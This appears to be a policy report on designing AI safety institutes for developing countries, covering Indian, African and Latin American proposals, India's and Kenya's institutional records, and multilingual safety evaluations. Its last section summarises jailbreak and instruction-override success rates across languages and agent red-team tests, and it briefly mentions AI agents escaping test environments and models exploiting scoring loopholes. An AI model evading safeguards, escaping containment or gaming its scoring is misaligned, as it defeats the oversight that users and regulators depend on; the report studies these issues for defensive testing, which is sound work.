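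### Proposals from India, Africa and Latin America

Other Indian authors proposed a model closer to the existing institutes. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) called for a body that would supply technical expertise and keep India involved in international talks. They expected companies to support it because testing at home could reduce pressure for burdensome regulation and make Indian products easier to sell abroad.

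Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, wanted the institute to concentrate on testing applications in sectors such as healthcare, finance and logistics, and to advise both officials and companies. She favoured a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office sets priorities and outside bodies do much of the work. These bodies would include universities, civil society groups and start-ups, and the start-ups might then help to write the standards for their own products.

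The idea of an Indian approach has remained popular. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that industry experts wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and focus on applications, though they disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

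African authors tend to put more weight on protecting people from harm, including harm by their own governments. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a continent-wide institute that would test locally developed models and study regional risks. It bases its argument on human rights and cites activists' fears about the Ugandan police's use of facial recognition. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, such as help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and where. Its examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal.

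Latin Americans have made related arguments. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives* lists Latin America and the Caribbean among the regions under-represented in AI development teams and training data. According to Orembo, Costa Rica's science minister said at a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

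South American governments have been more willing than India's to write AI laws. By February 2025, Brazil's Senate had approved a bill with stricter rules for riskier uses, and Chile's government had proposed a similar one, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). If such bills become law, regulators will need technical help to enforce them, and an institute that stayed out of regulation, as Chaudhuri wanted, would be little help.

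Small states are a different case again. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts developing countries into types by AI capability, with Pacific island states and Caribbean nations as examples of one type. A country of 100,000 people could hardly staff Chaudhuri's centre, although it might send someone to work there.

### Testing the premises

The case for a different design rests on several claims about developing countries, some of them much better supported than others.

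The claim that these countries use models made elsewhere is largely true. Africa has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and uses most of it to run models rather than train them, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs. The claim is less true of India, where several companies develop their own models, and it is not true of China. A country that only buys AI cannot fix a foreign model, but it can restrict the model's use, reject it, or choose another, so it needs tests that inform those decisions. Depending on foreign models also gives it a reason to look for faults in the models themselves, so the claim does not justify ignoring frontier research.

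The risks that developing countries face differ from those elsewhere mainly in degree. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) concluded that Africa does not have its own forms of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. A model that exploits loopholes in its scoring will do so wherever it is used, although unfamiliar languages and conditions may reveal faults that nobody noticed elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reached a similar conclusion about social harms. It traced them to inequality and imbalances of power, so marginalised people in Europe and North America may suffer them too.

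Local conditions can still make the same fault much more dangerous. Ireri and colleagues separate the hazard, or source of danger, from a society's vulnerability and from its exposure, meaning how far people and systems come into contact with it. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose is the same hazard everywhere, but an overworked nurse is less likely to catch the error. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage, and only 40% of its health facilities have reliable electricity.

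The severity of an economic loss also depends on the size of a country's economy. Some leading developers' safety policies define a severe or catastrophic economic loss as hundreds of billions of dollars. Kenya's annual output is about $130 billion, so a disaster could wipe out a full year's output without reaching that threshold. Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of 5% of a country's annual output instead, which would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. They accept that the exact percentage is debatable, but a relative threshold would at least cover severe losses in small economies.

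These differences justify different priorities and test conditions, but they don't require a separate science of testing. Ireri and colleagues recommend existing tools such as Inspect, the UK institute's free software, with tasks changed to include problems like scarce resources or poor connections. Their framework covers only sudden, large-scale harms that would not have happened without frontier AI, so it leaves out most of Orembo's examples, which cause harm gradually. An African institute would have to decide how to divide its time between sudden and gradual harms.

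Supporters also count a failure to gain from AI as a harm, which is reasonable in principle. If a woman has no midwife to consult, withholding a chatbot that would have helped her harms her, even though nobody will report it as an incident. But an institute that worries about missed benefits should measure whether those benefits are real. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, gives a cautionary example from farming. The Millennium Villages Project encouraged African farmers to grow maize, but many struggled to sell the surplus in distant markets, and the crop needed water that they often could not get.

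The weakest claim is that AI will reach people mainly through public services. The African Union does want faster adoption in government, farming, education and health, and in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million for AI tools in 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. But many people will use a chatbot on their own phones, and people can use AI for fraud or political disinformation without a government contract. An institute that advised only public buyers would miss much of this. Still, its advice is most likely to change decisions about public services, because the government is the customer.

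Finally, supporters value a seat in the bodies that set standards. The Tony Blair Institute counts 118 countries that take part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that countries have to attend such forums to learn about risks that others would not disclose voluntarily. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

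A seat in negotiations over AI rules is worth less to a country with nothing to contribute. Orembo says that Africa needs institutions that can produce evidence as well as a role in those negotiations. South Africa, for example, used its G20 presidency in 2025 to argue that developing countries should help write AI rules, but in April 2026 its government had to withdraw a draft AI policy because at least six of the 67 academic references were fabricated. Officials had used generative AI for the draft without checking the results.

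### Six tasks

The stronger parts of the case suggest a fairly practical institute that would produce documents and services particular people need, as in the table below.

| Task | Product | Main user |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for local use | A short report on where a product works and where it fails | The ministry, hospital or school that may adopt it |
| Advice on public procurement | Questions for bidders and standard contract terms | Purchasing officers |
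| Trial deployments | A report recommending that the buyer expand, change or stop a project | The official in charge of the service |
| Incident collection | A register of failures, with urgent warnings | Regulators, other buyers and developers |
| Training | Courses and placements in testing teams | Officials, auditors and local researchers |
| Representation abroad | Local test results and proposals for standards | Diplomats, foreign institutes and developers |

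A trial deployment is a limited, supervised use of a new AI application to find out whether and how it works. The organisers choose a few sites, keep a person in charge of important decisions and agree beforehand what would make them stop. They can learn things a laboratory test would not reveal, such as whether staff have time to read the system's advice or whether voice messages get through on a poor connection.

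A trial deployment is quicker and cheaper than a field experiment because it does not need a comparison group. Without one, however, it cannot establish that the system improved people's health or learning, because the same improvement might have happened anyway. Trials can also mislead if the organisers pick the best-run clinics. And a trial with no end date easily becomes a permanent service without anyone deciding to buy it.

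Incident collection would need help from outside government. Orembo points out that civil society groups often find harms long before these appear in official reports. People who lose a welfare payment because of an automated decision may be more willing to tell a local charity than the ministry that stopped the money. Segun and colleagues want something more ambitious, an early warning system that would detect deepfakes and organised disinformation as they spread, with test sets for more than 25 African languages. That would be a large project, and a politically sensitive one because a government could use the same system to watch its critics, so a simple register of failures is a safer start.

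Training is urgent where few people know how to test AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose data run to November 2023, found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Podar and colleagues suggest fellowships and joint research with established institutes.

The table leaves out Chaudhuri's laboratories and cheap computing power. They could be valuable, but they are meant to help people build AI products, while the other users need the institute to judge those products.

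### An example: buying a maternal-health chatbot

Suppose a state health department wants a chatbot to answer pregnant women's questions by text and voice message. A company has offered one built on a foreign model, and the department asks the institute whether to buy it.

Staff would start by asking what women do now. If they can phone a midwife, the chatbot has to be nearly as good as she is. If they have nobody to ask, a more limited tool might still help, as long as it reliably recognises emergencies. The institute and the department would also agree on the languages, the intended users and what the chatbot must not do, such as recommend a dose of medicine. At this stage they may find that a staffed telephone line would work better.

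Next, the institute drafts terms for the contract. It has to do so before the department signs, because the department loses most of its bargaining power afterwards. The main terms are:

- The institute may test the chatbot before launch and again whenever the company changes the underlying model.
- The company must report serious errors within a fixed time and supply conversation records with names removed.
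- The department may suspend the service without paying a penalty.
- Clinic staff or a telephone line must be ready to take over if it does.

At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, African experts similarly recommended including safety benchmarks in procurement and providing non-AI alternatives for critical services.

The institute then tests the product. Local midwives write questions as women would ask them, with spelling mistakes, mixed languages and euphemisms. Some questions describe danger signs such as bleeding, a severe headache with blurred vision, or a baby that has stopped moving. Two midwives grade each answer separately and treat a missed emergency as far more serious than clumsy wording. They also check the translations. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

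This test would need little computing. If the chatbot gives 2,000 answers of about 500 tokens each, the million tokens would cost around $10 at the lowest price that Ireri and colleagues quote for leading closed models, far less than the midwives' time would cost.

Suppose that 300 of the questions describe an emergency and the chatbot tells the woman to seek care every time. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as about 1% (three divided by 300, at 95% confidence). If 20,000 women a year described an emergency to the chatbot, it might miss up to 200 of them. The department can accept that risk or pay for a larger test. This estimate holds only if the midwives' questions resemble real ones, so a trial deployment would be a good next step.

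The trial might last three months and involve 20 clinics. At first a nurse approves every answer before the woman receives it, and later checks only a sample. Staff may discover problems that a more accurate model would not solve. For example, many women may share a phone with their husbands and not ask about certain subjects, or the chatbot may correctly send women to a clinic that has nobody on duty at night.

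At the end, the institute makes a recommendation, such as buying the chatbot, buying it only in the languages in which it passed, having the company fix it and try again, or rejecting it. The department decides and publishes its reasons with the institute's report. If it buys the chatbot, the institute collects reports of errors and repeats the test after each major update. The department also needs a plan for ending the service. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks for procedures to discontinue AI tools that fail to respect people's rights.

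The whole process could take six months or more, and a minister may already have announced a launch date. Ireri and colleagues warn that a highly localised evaluation can arrive too late to influence a decision. The institute could reduce this risk by reporting its first test results within weeks and by saving the midwives' questions to reuse when the next state wants a similar product.

### Objections and replies

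A body that both helps build AI products and judges them has a conflict of interest. If Chaudhuri's centre had provided the laboratory and computing power for the maternal-health chatbot, its directors and donors would want the project to succeed, and a bad test result would embarrass them. The US centre's comparisons of American and Chinese models raise a similar problem.

A country with enough specialists could solve this by separating the two jobs. A university could run the laboratories while an institute with its own director and budget runs the tests, so that nobody who worked on a product helps to evaluate it. A hub-and-spoke model makes this easier because the central office can give each test to a team that had no part in the product. In a country with a dozen specialists who have all worked together, separation would do little to make the tests independent, and it would be better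 to have a foreign institute check the most important results.

Outside money creates the same difficulty. Ireri and colleagues suggest that African evaluators apply to frontier developers for grants of computing power. This would save money, but a tester who relies on a company's grants may hesitate to criticise its model. *Towards tech self determination* (2024), a blog post on African technology policy, warns that an African institute could end up lending legitimacy to corporate plans. Public funding avoids that conflict of interest. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, British and Canadian development agencies support the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. However, such funding could end when foreign aid budgets change.

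Other critics say that a focus on local services ignores the gravest dangers. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross any border, and Wiaterek and colleagues want African leaders to pay attention to these threats as well as to bias. Podar and colleagues compare weak rules in one country to a leak in a bucket, citing the 2008 scandal over contaminated Chinese milk powder, which harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to ban the products. In India, this concern grew in 2026 after AI agents broke out of test environments at several leading companies. In response, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks and mandatory incident reporting.

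The critics are right that no institute can ignore frontier risks entirely. A small one could have a few people follow foreign results instead of repeating British tests, try open-weight models on the computer systems that local banks and hospitals use, and know whom to call in an emergency. India could afford a larger frontier team. But in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern there, because India is not yet advancing the frontier itself.

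"Local needs" could also become an excuse for weak scrutiny. A company might say that strict tests would deny poor people a useful service, and a minister in a hurry might agree. Podar and colleagues recall that in the 1980s and 1990s rich countries shipped toxic waste to countries with weaker environmental laws, and they fear AI companies could exploit weak rules in the same way. A government can also invoke local needs for its own purposes, such as buying a surveillance system that its courts would struggle to control.

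Local conditions are usually a reason for more testing. Orembo argues that voluntary commitments and transparency reports work only where courts, regulators and the press can act on what they reveal. Where these are weak, a buyer should demand more proof before launch, since remedies will be harder to get afterwards. An institute could make this a rule by adding local tests to the usual international ones and publishing its reasons whenever it leaves one out. It would still depend on ministers to act on a bad result. Chaudhuri proposed an institute without regulatory power. In that case, a law requiring public buyers to publish the institute's findings before signing a contract would at least make the findings harder to ignore.

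## What India, Kenya and other developing countries have set up

In January 2025 India's government announced an AI safety institute much like the one Indian authors had proposed, with a central office and projects at universities and companies. By October 2026 the programme behind it had 13 research projects, but one of the programme's senior officials still described formally constituting the institute as a future step. Kenya, by contrast, joined the international network in 2024, before it had announced an institute.

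### When India's institute began

Accounts of the institute's launch date differ. The Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, puts it in March 2024, but the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission that month, not the institute. The Mission is a national programme for computing power, datasets, training and start-ups, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion). The institute later became part of one of the Mission's seven "pillars", Safe and Trusted AI, which probably explains the confusion.

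At the end of 2024 the government was still discussing what the institute should be. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) had begun consulting by October, according to the law firm Ikigai Law (2025). In December Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. The junior minister Jitin Prasada answered neither question directly. His reply, published as the IT ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), mentions a consultation on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model" but is mostly about the Mission.

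India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the country's AI safety institute on 30 January 2025. The official account, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), says the institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) used the same words a day later.

Later official statements conflict on whether the institute exists. In November 2025 a committee appointed by the IT ministry called it "recently established" in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Three months later a government background paper, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed it among the institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), the Mission's chief operating officer,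 Sudeep Shrivastava, said on 7 October 2026 that the Mission intended to add projects once the institute had been formally constituted. This is the newspaper's paraphrase, but it is consistent with a Hindustan Times opinion piece from six days earlier that urged India to get its own institute.

These statements are easiest to reconcile if the institute exists as a programme but not yet as an organisation. Officials can call it established because researchers are working on projects under its pillar. But neither the announcement nor the guidelines' section on the institute names a director or gives a budget or staff numbers. The January 2025 date therefore refers to the institute's announcement rather than its founding.

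The delay could harm the institute because the government plans to "incubate" it inside the Mission, which has a four-year sunset clause. If the four years began when the cabinet approved the Mission, they will end in March 2028. An institute set up in early 2027 would then have about a year to secure its own funding or a place in another part of government.

### Thirteen projects without a formal centre

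In the official design, universities, start-ups and companies become spokes by taking on projects under the Safe and Trusted pillar. IndiaAI, the IT ministry division that runs the Mission, had selected the first eight projects by mid-October 2024 (News On AIR, 2024). That was three months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so they don't count as its work.

IndiaAI opened a second call for proposals in December 2024. It received more than 400 and announced five winners in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The number of applicants doesn't measure their quality, but it suggests that something other than a lack of interested researchers has held the institute back.

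The table below groups the 13 projects by subject. The IITs, IIITs and NITs are groups of Indian technology institutes, and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) is a standards body.

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Machine unlearning (1) | Making generative models forget chosen material (IIT Jodhpur) |
| Bias and fairness (4) | Synthetic data and other methods for reducing bias (IIT Roorkee); bias in health care systems (NIT Raipur); tools for assessing a model's fairness (IIIT Delhi and TEC); gender bias in language models for farming (Digital Futures Lab and Karya) |
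| Privacy and explanation (2) | Machine learning that protects privacy (IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC); explainable AI for security (Defence Institute of Advanced Technology and Mindgraph) |
| Auditing and governance (2) | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms (Civic Data Labs); Track-LLM, for assessing the risks and transparency of language models (Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC) |
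| Deepfakes (3) | Saakshya, a detection system (IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras); AI Vishleshak, which also covers forged signatures (IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh); detection of fake voices in real time (IIT Kharagpur) |
| Security testing (1) | Anvil, a tool for attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses (Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad) |

In machine unlearning, researchers try to alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen particular material. A developer cannot simply delete a document from a trained model, as they could from a dataset, because training spreads the document's influence across the model's parameters. Retraining the whole model without the document is expensive.

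The Jodhpur team wants to do this in open-source models with as little loss of performance as possible, according to a project list from the Press Information Bureau. If it succeeds, an Indian company could remove private records or dangerous instructions from a free foreign model before building a product on it. Copies that other people had already downloaded would not change. Someone would also have to check that the information was gone, since a reworded question might bring it back.

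The deepfake projects have more obvious users. A state forensic service is a partner in one of them, and India's 2026 rules on AI-generated content require platforms to remove harmful material faster. Police and platforms need to know how often a detector is wrong before they rely on it, particularly in court, so the published error rates will matter as much as the software.

The farming project is closest to what advocates of a different kind of institute wanted. It concerns a public need, examines harm to a particular group, and is meant to produce a benchmark anyone can use. For example, a model that treats every farmer as a man might give women worse advice about loans or land.

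The official descriptions give the projects' aims but not their results. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council expected some demonstrations at the New Delhi summit the following February, but noted that the institute was not yet on the agenda. In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", according to Business Standard. If he was right, the farming benchmark was still unfinished a year after IndiaAI had selected the project. His complaint does not cover other outputs, such as detection software or methods for unlearning.

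The selection also leaves some large gaps. The second call invited proposals on watermarking and risk assessment, but none of the five winners is listed under either theme. The programme barely covers frontier risks that worry Indian officials. None of the 13 titles mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI, or agents that escape human control, yet Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as reasons why AI urgently needs guardrails.

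### The institute's role in the 2025 guidelines

The November 2025 guidelines set out what the institute should do once it has the means. The committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI through existing sector regulators, rather than regulate the technology itself. The Reserve Bank of India would handle finance, for example. The institute would have no enforcement powers, but the committee called it the "main body" for guiding safe development and use, and gave it a long list of tasks:

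- test AI systems and study emerging risks;
- draft standards, evaluation metrics and testing frameworks with regulators;
- forecast AI's possible impact on online safety, privacy, labour and competition;
- promote tools for reducing bias and explaining decisions, and help develop tools for law enforcement;
- train people in AI safety and advise companies on voluntary measures;
- represent India in bodies such as the international network.

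The committee also wanted guidance notes on how existing laws apply to AI, and suggested the institute as one body that could write them. It proposed that an AI Governance Group, led by the government's principal scientific adviser, sit above the institute and coordinate policy across ministries. A committee of technical and policy experts would advise this group, and the institute would give both bodies risk assessments.

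This mandate is at least as broad as the UK institute's. Labour and competition alone could occupy several teams. The committee asked the government to give the institute "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat, but did not say how many people the work would take. An institute the size of Japan's, with about 30 staff, would have to leave most of the list to its partners.

Computing power should be less of a problem. In January 2025 the government expected to offer graphics processors for less than 100 rupees (a little over a dollar) an hour after a subsidy, and by February 2026 the Mission had acquired more than 38,000 of them. With access to these machines, the institute could test open-weight models itself.

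India's institute could have started by testing DeepSeek's models. When Vaishnaw announced the institute, he said that India could host these models on its own servers after security checks. Hosting therefore depended on the result of an evaluation, but the official account does not assign the checks to the institute. Eight months later, the US centre published its security tests of DeepSeek models. An Indian team could have run similar tests in several Indian languages before the models went onto Indian servers.

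### From voluntary guidelines to a promised law

The guidelines' committee also concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. But within a year, in April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a newly formed government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, would argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. Its name resembles that of the group the guidelines had proposed, but the two may not be the same.

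On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, which would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework for regulating AI (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). He went further on 23 October and said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. India's IT ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). There was worldwide concern about AI and encryption at the time.

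Vaishnaw has described the paper's subjects only in outline. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he called safety in the use of AI "the most important point" and wanted the paper to cover deepfakes and worker training. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) adds psychological risks and inclusive development. He expects industry to take main responsibility for preventing harm. These subjects are much closer to the study of AI's effects on people than to the frontier tests that dominate British and American work. However, the ministry's reason for the delay suggests that frontier models may now get more space.

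"Techno-legal" means building legal requirements into technical systems, so that software enforces some of the rules. India already does this with financial data. Under its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a digital token records a person's consent, and organisations share the data on the basis of that token. A similar rule for AI might require video generators to attach a record of each clip's origin. The guidelines' committee acknowledged that this approach has limits. Consent tokens can control which personal data go into training, but they do little to govern what the finished model does.

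Such a law would make a working institute more valuable, because somebody has to write the technical specifications, check that products meet them and notice when users get around them. The guidelines make the institute responsible for draft standards and testing methods, which is most of this work. If Parliament passes a law before the institute has staff, the regulators will have to build these skills separately or rely on the companies' own tests. In the meantime, a few specialists who followed frontier models could help the ministry decide which new developments should change its paper and which could wait.

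### Kenya's seat in the network

Kenya joined the international network through diplomacy. In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would take the last of the initial places, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The network did not require members to have an institute. Shortly before the first meeting, CSIS took the inclusion of Kenya, France and Australia as a sign that more institutes would follow. France's metrology laboratory and its computer science institute had announced a joint programme to evaluate AI. It is less clear which Kenyan office would do comparable work, and membership alone is not evidence that a country does any testing.

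The seat is still useful because Kenyan officials can hear about other members' methods early and object if a proposed standard assumes fast internet connections or users who speak English. But CSIS warns that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money, and that few government employees anywhere have the necessary expertise. The Global Partnership on AI, the United Nations and other forums compete for the same people. A small team could spend the hours it needs for testing on preparing for meetings.

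India has research projects but was not a member of the network in December 2025. Under the guidelines, the institute is meant to anchor India's participation, so the delay in setting it up may also be holding up India's entry. Kenya's case shows that a government can join first and build the technical body later. Shrivastava has said that India should take part in consultations on AI safety rules rather than leave them to the United States and China, whose presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Joining the network would be a modest step towards taking part.

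Other countries, such as Brazil and Chile, have AI bills, but these are steps towards regulation, not institutes. Singapore has a working institute, but the country is too wealthy to be a good guide to what most developing countries could afford.

| | India | Kenya | Singapore, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Announced in January 2025; formal constitution still to come in October 2026 | Network member; had not announced an institute when it joined | University-hosted centre, given the role of safety institute in May 2024 |
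| Budget | None stated for the institute; the whole Mission has 10,372 crore rupees | Unclear | Grant of 50 million Singapore dollars since October 2022 |
| Staff | None stated | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tasks | Testing, standards, risk research, training and representation, all proposed in the guidelines | Takes part in the network; domestic tasks unclear | Tests models across languages and studies social effects |
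| Published work | Descriptions of 13 projects; results unclear | Unclear | Research papers, including one on testing whole AI systems |

### How India's record compares with the proposals

On paper, India's institute would do about half of what a developing country's institute might usefully do. The guidelines list testing, training and representation abroad among its functions. They also call for a national database of AI incidents and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, but they list neither as a function of the institute. The government's background paper recommends training officials to buy AI well, but doesn't give the institute a role in procurement.

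The 13 projects match the proposals less closely. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable during the 2024 consultations wanted Indian safety benchmarks and continuous evaluation of systems after deployment. At least one project is meant to produce a benchmark, and ParakhAI could help outsiders audit systems already in use. But most teams are developing methods and software. Judging by their titles, none of the projects evaluates a particular product that a ministry is about to buy.

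India has therefore come closer to Chaudhuri's plan for university laboratories with cheap computing than to an institute that judges products for public buyers. It also has the conflict of interest that comes with such a plan, because the Mission funds Indian language models, start-ups and applications as well as safety research, and wants all of them to succeed. If the institute remains inside the Mission, its staff may have to publish bad results about products their managers have funded. A separate director and budget, and a rule that the institute publishes its evaluations, would reduce the pressure on them.

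The government could settle those points when it formally sets up the institute, but testing can start sooner. By January 2025 the Mission had identified 18 applications to support, in areas such as farming, climate change and learning disabilities. A small team could evaluate the ones closest to release, using the fairness and auditing tools that Indian researchers are developing. It could then give each ministry a short report before the ministry adopts a product.

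## Whether safety tests carry over to other languages and settings

Much of the case for institutes in the Global South rests on a factual claim: a model that testers judge safe in English may not be safe in Telugu or Kiswahili. Three different failures could make this true:

- A model refuses a dangerous request in English but helps when someone makes the same request in another language.
- A model gets the words right but misses what they mean to the people who use them.
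- A model causes a kind of harm that English test sets usually leave out, such as abuse based on caste.

Testers who translate an English test set may find that a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in the new language. They are unlikely to find idioms that the model misunderstands, and they cannot find harms that the original set doesn't cover. Most of the published evidence is about refusals.

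### The international network's joint tests

By February 2025, members of the international network had tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute led the exercise, though *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reports the results.

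The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third AI model graded the answers as acceptable or not. People from the participating institutes then graded them too, and the human grade counted when the two disagreed.

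On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The gap affected Mandarin and Japanese as well as languages with little online text. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japan's own analysis found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

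English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, more than the usual gap between languages. A Kenyan buyer might therefore gain more by choosing the safer model than by waiting for developers to close the language gap.

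Some of the good scores are misleading. In Telugu, one model gave more than three-quarters of its answers in English, and other answers were so garbled or irrelevant that they counted as harmless. The exercise was also small. Singapore's reported results come from one run in each language, and one person graded all the Telugu answers.

In July 2025 the network tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, this time including Hindi. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Their combined pass rate was about 40% in English and 35% in Kiswahili, a difference that could easily be chance. Only one of the agents did better in English overall. To pass a harmless task, an agent had to complete it safely or ask for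 clarification, so a clumsy agent could fail without doing anything dangerous.

The Korean team's comparison is more informative because it used the same tasks in both languages. Among 239 pairs of results, an agent passed only in English in 50 cases and only in Korean in nine. That imbalance is too large to be chance, although differences between graders may explain part of it.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

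Later research suggests that the problem is smaller in the strongest models than in the weakest. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. An AI grader labelled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

That figure sounds worse than it is. If each of the 12 answers independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 14% of the time. A refusal in Hindi and a safe answer in Tamil also count as a disagreement, though neither harms anyone.

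The rates of unsafe answers are more useful. They were 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini, but nearly half for two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also more consistent across languages than the two small models. Developers therefore seem able to reduce the problem. But these models differ in size, age and maker, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from this comparison how fast the gap is closing. An institute could measure this by running the same prompts on each new generation of models.

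Other evidence shows that the gap has not closed. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) found critical gaps in models' safeguards in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A year later, people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and Asia-Pacific languages, and found "inadequate multilingual protections", according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also says that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages.

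The gap in refusals between languages is probably shrinking for the best models, but it may still be large for people who use small, free ones. Better fluency could also make the remaining failures more dangerous, because a criminal might be able to use a fluent answer in Telugu but would get little from a garbled one.

### Misunderstood meanings and missing harms

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi at the launch of a research network in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). A pregnant woman whose waters have broken needs to go to a clinic, but the local phrase for waters breaking literally means that she has thrown away water. A chatbot that takes the phrase literally will miss the emergency.

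A test of refusals would not find this mistake, because the woman is not asking for anything harmful. Testers would have to know the phrase, include it in a realistic message and check whether the chatbot sends her to a clinic. They would also need to know which version of a language people speak. At the same event, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that people in Nairobi speak very differently from people in Mombasa, so a good score in standard Kiswahili may not apply to either city.

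Translating a test or grading it under another country's law can change what it measures. In the joint exercise, the Malay version of an English prompt to "forge" handwriting used a word that means "copy". This gave less cause for a refusal, so the model's answer was little evidence of how well its safeguards work in Malay. In another case, graders working under Canadian law found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poetry did not describe a violation, because his copyright had expired in Canada.

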